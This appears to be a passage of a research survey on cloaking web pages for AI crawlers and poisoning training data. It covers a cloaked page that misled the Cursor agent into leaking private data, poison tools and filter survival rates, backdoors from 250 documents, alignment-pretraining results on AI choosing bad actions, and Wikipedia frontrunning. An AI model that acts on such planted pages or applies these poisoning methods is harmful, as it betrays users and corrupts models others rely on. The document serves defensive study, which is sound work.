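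Shaked Zychlinski of the software security company JFrog ran the other test, described in *A Whole New World* (2025). It used cloaking against Cursor, an AI coding agent that can act as well as read. Zychlinski built an internal website with technical documentation for programmers. When the server recognised an AI agent, it sent a different page designed to make the agent reveal private information from the user's computer. The page misled Cursor whether it ran on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

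Zychlinski does not report the number of attempts per model. All three models are more than a year old, so newer ones may well be harder to fool. Cloaking keeps the page away from everyone who might report it, because people and security crawlers get the harmless documentation. It does not make the page more persuasive, so an agent that refused such a request on a public page would presumably refuse it on a cloaked one.

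Agents are often easy to identify even when they do not give a name. Zychlinski points out that many run on the same few automation programs, which leave traces in the browser, and connect from data centres. They may also fill in a form instantly or move the mouse in ways a person would not. Among other defences, the paper proposes that agents vary these details to blend in with human visitors, much as a search engine does when it disguises its crawler. This would make cloaking against agents harder, but it would have the same drawback for honest site owners as keeping crawler addresses secret.

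## Whether text meant for crawlers reaches training sets

A page served to a training crawler can affect a model only if its text gets into a training set. The crawler has to fetch the page, the altered text has to end up in the extracted copy, and the curation pipeline has to keep it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, treat the chance of getting through every step as a product of probabilities. For a page that a seeder owns, the product is

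P(included) = P(fetched) × P(captured | fetched) × P(kept | captured)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the last term is the chance that the pipeline keeps text that the crawler has captured. For example, suppose a seeder publishes 1,000 pages. The crawler fetches 40% of them, 90% of the fetched copies contain the altered text, and the pipeline keeps 5% of those. The training set then receives 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 18 pages. Even if the crawler captured the altered text of every page, only 50 would reach the training set.

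Outsiders can't measure these probabilities for GPTBot or ClaudeBot, because AI companies don't publish what their crawlers fetch or store. Common Crawl publishes its index and archived pages, so the best evidence concerns its crawler, CCBot. Much of that evidence comes from decoy text that site owners generate for AI crawlers.

### Decoys for crawlers

The pseudonymous programmer Aaron B released Nepenthes in January 2025. It is a tarpit, a program that answers a crawler with an endless series of generated pages that link only to more such pages. It sends the pages slowly to waste the crawler's time. According to the developer's description, quoted by OSnews, it can also fill them with babble meant to harm models trained on it. A Markov chain produces the babble by choosing each word based on which words followed the previous ones in some sample text. The result sounds normal for a few words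 at a time but makes no sense as a whole.

404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* reports that Aaron B released the tool partly because of stories about crawlers overwhelming websites. In one case, OpenAI's training bot had hit a site more than 3 million times in a day. Aaron B also had a political motive, describing the release as an expression of rage at the internet becoming "a money extraction panopticon".

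Gergely Nagy, a software developer, built Iocaine on the same idea. According to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, AI crawlers were using nearly all of Nagy's bandwidth, and Nagy said that Iocaine got rid of about 94% of the bot traffic. Iocaine's documentation describes a form of cloaking in which AI crawlers are meant to get generated garbage while every other visitor gets the normal site. It also calls for making AI poisoning "the norm".

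AI Labyrinth, a Cloudflare service, is milder. *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) explains that blocking a bot prompts its operator to try something else, whereas a maze of AI-written pages wastes the bot's resources without alerting the operator. The maze also helps Cloudflare identify bots, since no person would follow four links into it. The pages contain real scientific facts unrelated to the site, because Cloudflare did not want to spread misinformation. Cloudflare shows the links to these pages only to suspected scrapers, so a verified crawler should never see them.

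Poison Fountain is a service that generates text and code that read normally but contain mistakes, and site owners can send crawlers to it. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the people behind it agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity and say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". One of them told The Register that the technology has already spread worldwide and nobody can stop it, which leaves only weapons. According to SC Media, the project drew on research showing that a small amount of bad data can impair a model.

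| Tool | Intended audience | What the decoy contains | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes | Any crawler that enters the maze | Links and optional babble | Wasting crawlers' time |
| Iocaine | AI crawlers the site recognises | Strings of words, titles and links | Keeping crawlers off the real site and feeding them garbage |
| AI Labyrinth | Suspected scrapers | True but irrelevant text | Wasting scrapers' resources and identifying them |
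| Poison Fountain | Crawlers that site owners pass on | Plausible text and code with errors | Damaging models |

Of these groups, Poison Fountain's operators most resemble seeders, although they want to make models worse in general rather than teach them anything specific.

### What Common Crawl stored

People disagree about whether these tools work. Among Reddit threads with testable claims, 11 had people saying that the tools' output gets past the filters on training data, and 16 had people expecting the filters to remove it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected these threads for *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) and set out to test who was right.

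The researchers, most of them at the German security research centre CISPA, searched Reddit for web addresses where people said they were serving decoy text. They kept eight of the 173 candidates after discarding news links, code hosts and the like. They looked these up in Common Crawl's six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, then downloaded every archived page to check that it contained decoy text.

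| Site | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| Home-made tarpit on a blogger's website | 179 | 55 |
| Poison Fountain feed | 14 | 14 |
| Five other sites | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The blogger's tarpit reused a small pool of pages under many addresses, so most captures of it were duplicates. No two captures of Poison Fountain were the same, because it generates new content for every request.

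The five sites without stored decoy text failed for different reasons. Common Crawl had no record of one, an independent copy of Poison Fountain, so its crawler, CCBot, apparently never fetched it. Another used scripts to build its text in the visitor's browser, and CCBot, which doesn't run scripts by default, stored the page without that text. One site blocked AI crawlers, one returned only "too many requests" messages, and one served ordinary blog posts.

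Zhang and colleagues also tested how long a tarpit can occupy a crawler. They ran their own crawler on a private copy of Iocaine and on an ordinary site with similar pages. It finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. On Iocaine it found more than four new addresses per request and still had 5,053 waiting when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests, so a crawler without its own limit would keep requesting pages indefinitely.

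These results show that decoy text gets stored, but not that anyone has cloaked a page against CCBot. The tools' developers ran all three of the captured sites, at addresses publicised on Reddit. The Poison Fountain feed served text to anyone, whatever page they requested. Nepenthes traps "just about anything" that enters, in its developer's words, and 404 Media gave its readers a link to explore the maze. CCBot probably received the same sort of text from these sites as a human visitor would have.

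Two other websites, a documentation site and a code-hosting site run by Iocaine's developer, come closer to cloaking. Common Crawl had stored 4,353 distinct decoy documents from them, far more than from the other three sites together. Zhang and colleagues left these out of the main count because the addresses did not appear in the Reddit posts they studied. Since Iocaine is meant to give garbage only to AI crawlers, CCBot may well have received pages that people did not. Confirming this would require fetching the same addresses as an ordinary visitor, but the study looked only at the archived copies.

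### What the filters kept

Zhang and colleagues then rebuilt the curation pipelines of four public training sets and ran decoy text through them. Three sets (FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline) consist of web text from Common Crawl, and the fourth, StarCoder2's, consists of computer code. The table gives the share of documents that survived each text pipeline. For comparison, it includes an unfiltered sample from Common Crawl and genuine technical documentation.

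| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Nepenthes, imitating books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes pages archived by Common Crawl | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

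The pipelines kept few of the unfiltered pages partly because all three filter for English and only 28.1% of the pages were in English. If the pipelines removed every non-English page, FineWeb's kept about 31% of the English pages and C4's kept about 54%. On that assumption, C4's pipeline kept Poison Fountain's text at roughly the same rate as ordinary English pages, and FineWeb's kept it at less than half the rate.

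DCLM-baseline's pipeline is so strict that it kept only 1.2% of documents taken from the finished FineWeb set. The low share it kept from Poison Fountain therefore doesn't show that it detected the errors. It also kept a larger share of the archived Nepenthes pages, which are nonsense, than of the unfiltered web.

The pipelines filtered documents by their form and did not check whether they were true. Three annotators read 322 Poison Fountain documents and found at least one error in 68% of them. One document was a fluent news report about a baseball game involving the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that does not exist. A single formatting rule accounted for nearly all the Poison Fountain text that the pipelines removed, but it removed genuine technical documentation even more often.

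The results for code were starker. StarCoder2's pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Of the code that the annotators checked, 66.5% was defective before filtering and 65.2% afterwards. (StarCoder2 draws on files in public code collections, so this result matters only if someone puts the faulty code there. A web page on its own would not be enough.)

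Some pipelines also use a classifier trained to recognise good writing. DCLM-baseline's classifier scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above the threshold for keeping it, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the unfiltered crawl. This is probably because most of Poison Fountain's text looks like technical documentation, which such classifiers tend to favour.

Whether nonsense text survived filtering could depend on page format alone. FineWeb's pipeline kept 69.1% of the archived documents from the blogger's tarpit. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the tarpit's pages with their own nonsense text and changed only the format, the survival rate ranged from zero to 91.9%, so a single survival rate for decoy text would mean very little.

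These filters check only the stored copy of a page, not whether other visitors received the same one, so a cloaked page goes through the same tests as any other page. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking facts, running code and looking at where a document came from. The four pipelines did none of these to test for truth or deception. The researchers could not test the private pipelines of AI companies, which may be better.

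### One page in FineWeb

A rebuilt pipeline can only predict what a real training set contains, so Zhang and colleagues also checked a real one, the released version of FineWeb, which covers Common Crawl's archives up to June 2025. Of the three captured sites, only the Nepenthes maze was archived early enough to be included. Common Crawl had stored 53 of the maze's pages in four crawls in 2025, separately from the 704 captures of 2026.

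The researchers searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two of those crawls and found one page from the maze. The page included the words "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter had rated the page as English with 98.5% confidence. Its timestamp matched Common Crawl's record to the second, so there is little doubt about where it came from.

One page is also what the survival rate predicted. The crawl that contained it held 34 captures from the maze, and FineWeb's rebuilt pipeline had kept 3.0% of archived maze pages:

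34 × 0.030 = 1.02

This is a weak test of the prediction, though. If the true survival rate were 3.0% and the pages were independent, the chance of finding none would have been about 36%. Finding one page would not have been very surprising at a rate of 1% or 10% either. The find is more valuable as proof that text from a tarpit has got from a website into a published training set.

### Comments on other people's pages

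Someone who wants to influence a training set does not need to own a website. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted under somebody else's article would reach a training set. They multiplied a series of probabilities, starting with the chance that a page accepts comments. They did not include the chance that a page is crawled, because they started from pages that Common Crawl had already fetched.

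They scanned 181,857 such pages and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid interfering with real sites, they replaced comments in the stored copies with their own text, short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the copies through the tools used for Dolma 3, a public training set. The extraction step kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed the general rules, 40.4% of those passed the language filter and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter, which comes to about 5.5%. The whole product is

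0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so 0.13% of the pages in Common Crawl would be about twice that share.

The estimate is probably too high for an outsider with no accounts. Graf and colleagues treated any page with comments as open to new comments, but in a larger count, only about 23% of pages with comment systems let people post without registering. Counting only those pages would cut the result to roughly 0.03%. Moderators and spam filters would also remove some comments, and the researchers acknowledge that protections on the live sites may make their figure too high.

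A seeder who owns the page does not need to find one that accepts comments. The last two terms multiply to about 4%, close to the 3.0% that Zhang and colleagues measured for archived Nepenthes pages in a different pipeline. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the survival rates they measured varied so much with format.

Graf and colleagues looked for advertisements bought through automated exchanges in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's archive and found no text advertisements. This is because such advertisements usually load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and even then most sit in separate frames whose text stays out of the page. The finding does not apply to the advertisements that TIME serves to bots, which are part of the page's own text. The study excluded such directly placed advertising.

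Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on several kinds of planted text. Claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3% of the rewritten documents, while random gibberish survived in 1.2%. Rewriting therefore offers little protection against someone who plants ordinary claims in normal prose.

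### Whether planted comments changed a model

Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. The models were very small by current standards, with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The researchers then compared the probabilities that each model assigned to a sentence praising the promoted brand and to the same sentence with the names swapped. An unbiased model would assign the higher probability to the sentence praising the promoted brand about half the time.

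They tested each model twice, once after its main training and again after instruction tuning, which turns a raw model into an assistant by training it on example conversations. The table shows how many percentage points more often these models favoured the promoted brand than models of the same size trained without the planted text.

| Model size | Planted share of training text | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
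|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | 0.001% | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 260 million | 0.1% | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the planted text clearly worked, and at the smallest planted share it worked better on larger models. Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. In the largest model, an effect of about two or three points remained at planted shares of both 0.001% and 0.1%. Some of that may be noise, because there were only 20 test comparisons for each pair of brands.

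Those figures are for text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. Plain text without speaker labels would look more natural on a web page. It worked about as well before instruction tuning, but in the 1.3-billion-parameter model its effect disappeared after it.

This is discouraging for a seeder who wants to promote a brand, since people mostly use instruction-tuned models. Today's models are far larger and are trained for much longer, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in one of them. If the trend in the table continued, though, little of the effect would remain.

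### What 250 documents can do

Graf and colleagues used a target of 250 documents to judge whether an attack through comments was practical. At their inclusion rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get that many into a training set. The target of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others.

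Souly and colleagues studied backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger phrase, then does something the attacker chose. In their main experiment, the trigger made the model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. A hundred documents weren't enough to poison the models, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large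 models much harder to poison.

In a second experiment, the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. The backdoor's success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. They also left open whether more complicated behaviour would need more poisoned documents.

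The number probably does not apply to beliefs. A trigger is a rare phrase, so almost nothing else in the training text teaches the model what should follow it, whereas a claim about Citroën competes with everything else people have written about the company. A belief should also show up however someone asks the question, while a backdoor needs to work only when the attacker uses the trigger.

The documents were also much longer than comments. They averaged 1,680 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The smallest amount of text that Graf and colleagues gave their 1.3-billion-parameter model was slightly larger, at about 520,000 tokens, which would fill roughly 10,000 comments. It moved the model's preference by 11.2 points before instruction tuning and 2.3 points afterwards. The two experiments used different models and measures,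 but the 250 documents produced a reliable backdoor, while a similar amount of text produced a modest preference in Graf and colleagues' model.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports more direct evidence from an experiment with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained it further on documents supporting 40 false facts and varied the number of documents per fact. The model's belief rate was 0.08 with one document per fact and 0.28 with 100, but only 0.32 with 500. Using more than 250 documents per fact evidently didn't make the model believe the facts reliably, even though the documents were concentrated in this training. A seeder's documents would be scattered through an enormous amount of other text.

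How readily a model adopts a false claim also depends on the claim. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued training models on text with various proportions of false statements. A higher proportion led to more false answers, but some facts were harder to displace than others under the same exposure. Answers often changed suddenly, and in one example a model that had correctly answered "puck" began to answer "ball". The number of documents needed to change a model's answer therefore probably varies from claim to claim.

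### Text about how AI behaves

Some seeders may care less about facts than about how future models act. They might publish stories in which AI systems are honest and accept being shut down, in the hope that models trained on them will behave the same way. Someone with worse intentions could publish the opposite. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*.

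The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and changed only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in difficult situations. The synthetic documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

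The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, told it that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

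| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Questions they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new situations, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not, possibly because ordinary web text already contains many stories about dangerous AI and adding more changes little. The filtered model's result fits this explanation, since removing the existing discussion considerably reduced bad choices.

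Some of the effect lasted through later training. The model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text, after both had gone through instruction tuning and training on preferred answers and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. In some other versions of the experiment, where they added the bad examples late, the harm lasted.

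These results are much more encouraging for a seeder than the brand-preference results, but the experiments used a very large amount of text. Models given good or bad examples throughout training received about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic text, an average of over 2,700 documents per question. Even when the researchers added the text only near the end of training, they used about 500 million tokens, more than a thousand times as much as the 250 documents in the backdoor experiment. They leave open whether a fixed amount would be enough for larger models. They also tested the models only on simple two-way choices and did not try the heavier reinforcement learning that AI companies now use.

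Timing is another difficulty for a seeder. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples in the last tenth of the main training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes building an assistant's character into a model by adding written reflections to its training documents. It reports the best results on following a set of principles and on moral dilemmas about AI risk when the reflections were added from the very start of training. In both cases the people training the model decided how much text to add and when to add it, which a seeder who gets a page into Common Crawl cannot do.

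## What cloaking would add to a seeding campaign, and who could see it

A seeder does not have to hide text to get it into a training set. Every reader of a page could see comments like those that Graf and colleagues studied, and training sets already contain a good deal of government propaganda. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traced state media through FineWeb's data and found that state media supply a substantial share of the text in several languages with little online text, up to 17.8% for Uyghur. Cloaking would hide such text from people but would not help it get through a curation pipeline, so it is worth the trouble only to a seeder who has something to lose by being seen.

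### Who can obtain the altered copy

Suppose a regional news site sends GPTBot an article falsely claiming that a local politician took bribes. Everyone else who opens the same URL gets an ordinary article about the politician, and the site checks IP addresses so that only the real GPTBot gets the false one. The table compares this case with search spam.

| | Search spam | Seeding |
|---|---|---|
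| Who receives the harmful copy | People who click a search result | The training crawler |
| How an outsider can get it | By looking like a customer | By connecting from the crawler's own addresses, which outsiders can't normally do |
| What the crawler's operator already has | The page written for search engines | The harmful copy |
| What the operator lacks | The harmful copy | The harmless page that people see |

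Wang and colleagues' Dagger system could catch sites that cloaked by IP address because scammers have to show the scam to their customers. The news site shows its readers only the ordinary article, and a researcher who copies GPTBot's name from a university network gets that article too, so an outsider who compares the two pages finds no difference. If a seeder checks only the name, an outsider could still catch the cloaking by copying it, which is how Schmalbach found TIME's advertisements for bots.

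OpenAI would be much better placed to detect cloaking than the outside researcher, and in some ways better placed than Google is with search spam. Google may need a very convincing disguise to see a scam, because a search cloaker can withhold it from any visitor it doubts. OpenAI would already have the bribery article in storage and would need only the ordinary article, which the news site gives to any visitor it does not recognise as GPTBot. Even if the site suspected that a visitor came from OpenAI and sent the ordinary article as a precaution, OpenAI would get the copy it was missing.

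The seeder's best response would be to recognise OpenAI's second visit too and send the bribery article again, so that the two copies match. This is risky because the seeder would have to guess which unfamiliar visitors come from OpenAI, and any outsider mistaken for OpenAI would see the false article.

A few other people could find the false article. A company that relays the site's traffic, as Cloudflare does for many sites, handles both versions. Anyone who can inspect the server's files could find the rule for which version to serve. If the campaign works, people will also see the claim in a chatbot's answers, but if the model learned it in training, the chatbot may be unable to identify its source.

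### What outsiders can check in Common Crawl

If the news site also sends the bribery article to CCBot, the false copy becomes public. Anyone, including the politician, can look up the address in Common Crawl's index, download the stored page and compare it with the live one.

Outsiders already search this archive on a large scale. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched part of the October 2025 crawl for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in pages to take control of AI systems that read them. Prompt injections look suspicious by themselves, but an auditor would probably notice a fluent article about a politician only by comparing the archived copy with the live page.

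The two copies in that comparison come from different times, so the site could say that it had published the bribery story by mistake and corrected it a week later. The archive alone could not disprove this. A page that changes on every visit is even harder to check. Zhang and colleagues could not trace Poison Fountain's constantly changing output by matching its content, so they had to rely on the crawl records.

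The archive also shows only what CCBot received. A seeder who wants to influence only OpenAI's models can send CCBot the ordinary article, and the archive will then contain nothing unusual.

### Pages that change after someone has checked them

An attacker can also deliberately exploit the passage of time, without recognising any visitor. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls one such attack split-view poisoning. It works against datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the content itself. LAION-400M, for example, lists the addresses and captions of about 400 million images, so anyone training on them has to download the images again.

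Months or years can pass between when a dataset's maintainers look at an image and when somebody downloads it. If the website's domain name expires in the meantime, an attacker can buy it and put a different image at the old address, which the dataset still pairs with the original caption. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M's images in 2023. They also bought some expired domains from each of ten datasets and counted the visitors who were working through the datasets' lists of addresses. Over six months they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they sent only error messages.

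Split-view poisoning differs from cloaking in that the copy a visitor gets depends on when they visit, not on who they are. After the attacker has changed the picture, everyone who opens the address gets the new one, so an outsider can see it without any disguise. On the cloaked news site, two people can open the same address at the same time and get different articles.

Carlini and colleagues propose a cryptographic hash as a defence. This is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a completely different code. The maintainers publish the hash of each image as they first saw it. The downloading program calculates the hash of what it receives and discards the image if the two don't match. Six of the ten datasets adopted this check. It also rejects images that have only been resized. Of the 2.9 million images from one 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023,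 the check would have discarded more than 60%, because only 1.1 million matched the originals.

A hash shows whether a copy matches an earlier one. If the earlier copy was genuine, the hash can therefore detect a later change, whether that change depends on the date or on who requests the page. It would not detect the bribery article, because GPTBot's first copy is already false and the hash would match it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare its pages with.

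Their second attack, frontrunning, is closer to what a seeder does. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, which training sets use. An attacker who knows when the snapshot will reach an article can insert a falsehood just beforehand, and it will stay in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live site minutes later. The researchers could usually predict the time to within about half an hour, and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way if nothing else prevented it. A cloaker who owns the site does not have to predict the timing, because the server can detect the crawler when it arrives.

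### The Pravda network, which hides nothing

The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages, is the best-known campaign that investigators have accused of seeding. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed it in February 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network writes nothing itself and collects material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that it published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

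Few people seem to read the network's sites. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. Partly for this reason, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested in February 2025 that the real audience was chatbots, and warned of "LLM grooming". A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers.

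*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes that figure, criticising NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. For the paper, researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots repeatedly in April 2025. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning or as one side of a dispute. Almost all the citations came from questions about obscure claims. The paper therefore blames data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a chatbot searching the web finds mainly propaganda.

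A much larger study also found little sign of the Pravda network. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during the Latvian election of 2026. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 4.0% for answers in Latvian. But the network accounted for only 1% of those citations, and most of the rest went to Russian state media and institutions that operate under their own names.

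GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports more worrying results. It tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites cover and mainstream media do not. Each model repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of its 128 answers, but many of these answers attributed or questioned the claim. Mistral presented such claims as true in about a third of all its answers, and Claude did so in about a fifth.

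The choice of topics helps reconcile these results. GDI deliberately chose topics with no good sources, while the Latvian study covered an election that many outlets reported on. All of these later studies tested systems that could search the web, so none of them isolates what a model learned in training. Nobody has publicly measured whether the Pravda network has changed a model through training.

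### What a seeder would gain by hiding

Because the Pravda sites are public, investigators could list them, and a developer can use such a list to remove the whole network. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers excluded domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from its training data. They believed they were the first to filter training data for Russian state propaganda in this way. If that is right, exposure had done less to keep the network out of training data than one might expect, at least among developers who describe their filters.

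Investigators would find nothing to list in a cloaked campaign. Because no reader would have seen the article, the politician in the invented example could not demand a correction or sue, the hosting company would get no complaints, and fact-checkers would not write about the claim. Hiding the claim from fact-checkers may be the most useful part of the concealment, because articles debunking a public falsehood can also end up in training sets, where they would compete with it.

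Hiding the text also lets a seeder use a website whose reputation would suffer if readers saw it. The Pravda network had so few readers that there was little point in hiding text from them, but a respected newspaper could not publish the bribery article openly without its readers noticing. The newspaper's domain is also less likely to be on anyone's list of domains to remove.

The newspaper need not be involved. A seeder could break into its site and use cloaking to hide the change, as search spammers do. The owner would see a normal page but might still find the added code on the server.

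Cloaking is probably more useful for planting backdoors than for planting beliefs. A reader might well notice a page with a trigger phrase and gibberish, like those Souly and colleagues used, and the attacker doesn't need people to repeat it. At the other extreme, someone who publishes stories about honest and cooperative AI systems has no obvious reason to hide them.

### What hiding would cost

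The main drawback is probably that text shown only to training crawlers doesn't reach chatbots that search the web, which is the route by which researchers have observed Russian propaganda getting into people's answers. A seeder could try to show the altered text to retrieval fetchers too, but many of them are hard to identify. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) used marker text on test websites to work out which visitors were supplying pages to chatbots. Many of the chatbots seemed to take their material from search engines' results instead of visiting the sites. To reach those chatbots, the seeder would have to show the altered text to search engines as well.

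The altered text would also not reach any training crawler that the site fails to recognise, or anyone who copies the public page and sells it to a developer.

People can't quote or copy a cloaked claim, because they never see it. They can still link to the page, since the honest version has the same address, so crawlers should have no more trouble finding it. But when a false story spreads in public, other people retell it in their own words on sites the seeder doesn't own, so removing the original site achieves less. GDI saw a possible sign of this when it gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Without the list, those sites turned up in the searches for 30 of 34 answers, and with it, for only one. Yet about the same number of answers agreed with the false claim, 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. Other sites may have been carrying the same claims, though the numbers are small.

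A cloaked claim appears only on sites that the seeder controls, so it would be vulnerable to a defence that Carlini and colleagues mention, which is to trust an item only if it appears on many different websites. That rule would also discard a lot of true information that only one site has published.

Finally, the difference between the two copies is evidence against the seeder. A newspaper that publishes a false story can say it made a mistake or trusted a bad source. It would find it much harder to explain why it served the story only to GPTBot. A crawler operator that found such a page would have good reason to distrust everything else it had collected from the site, including pages whose copies matched.

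### Whether anyone has done it

There is no publicly documented case of a covert campaign cloaking text for training crawlers to change what future models learn. TIME's advertisements are labeled, and SPLX and Zychlinski built their false pages as demonstrations aimed at systems that fetch pages while performing a task.

Poison Fountain comes closest to a covert seeding campaign that uses cloaking. Its developer publishes settings for common web servers that send its faulty text to AI crawlers while people get the normal site. That is cloaking, but the developer announced it on Reddit and is not trying to teach models any particular belief. The developer also released 11 new versions of the text generator between February and June 2026, and each took effect at once on every participating site without the owners doing anything. A covert seeder could run many sites from one place in the same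 way. It is unclear how many owners have joined.

The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because an outsider cannot search for pages altered for GPTBot. Only OpenAI has the copies that GPTBot received. Carlini and colleagues were able to search for split-view poisoning by comparing images from two datasets with the originals and checking whether the domains had changed hands. They found no sign that anyone had used it. The comparison turned up one suspicious domain in the smaller dataset, but its new owner was only showing advertisements.

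## How a comparison crawl for training data could work

An AI company could look for pages altered for its crawler by fetching some of them again as an ordinary visitor and comparing the copies, as search engines have done. There seems to be no public account of an AI company or dataset builder doing this, so the procedure below is a proposal based on search practice. The lack of a public account is weak evidence that nobody does it, because a company that ran such checks would have good reason to hide them from people who plant altered pages.

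### The procedure

The audit would have five steps:

1. Group the stored pages by site and draw a random sample that covers as many sites as possible.
2. Fetch each sampled page again soon afterwards, using an ordinary browser on a network with no visible connection to the crawler's operator.
3. Repeat that fetch later to find out how much the page changes by itself.
4. Extract the text from all the copies with the software that prepares text for training, and calculate how much of the crawler's text is missing from both of the visitor's copies.
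5. If a lot is missing, check more pages from the same site. If the crawler keeps getting different text there, hold the site's pages back from the training set or ask someone to review them.

The first step could use a sample like the one in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, for which Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) drew about 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl's archives to estimate how much of the web is AI-written. They sorted domains into six tiers by how well other sites link to them, took every domain in the top tier and a sample of the rest, then picked pages at random within each domain. This gave them enough pages from the top tier, which holds only 2.7% of the total. An audit could use the same tiers to check prominent sites more heavily, since a seeder gains most from hiding text on a site that people trust.

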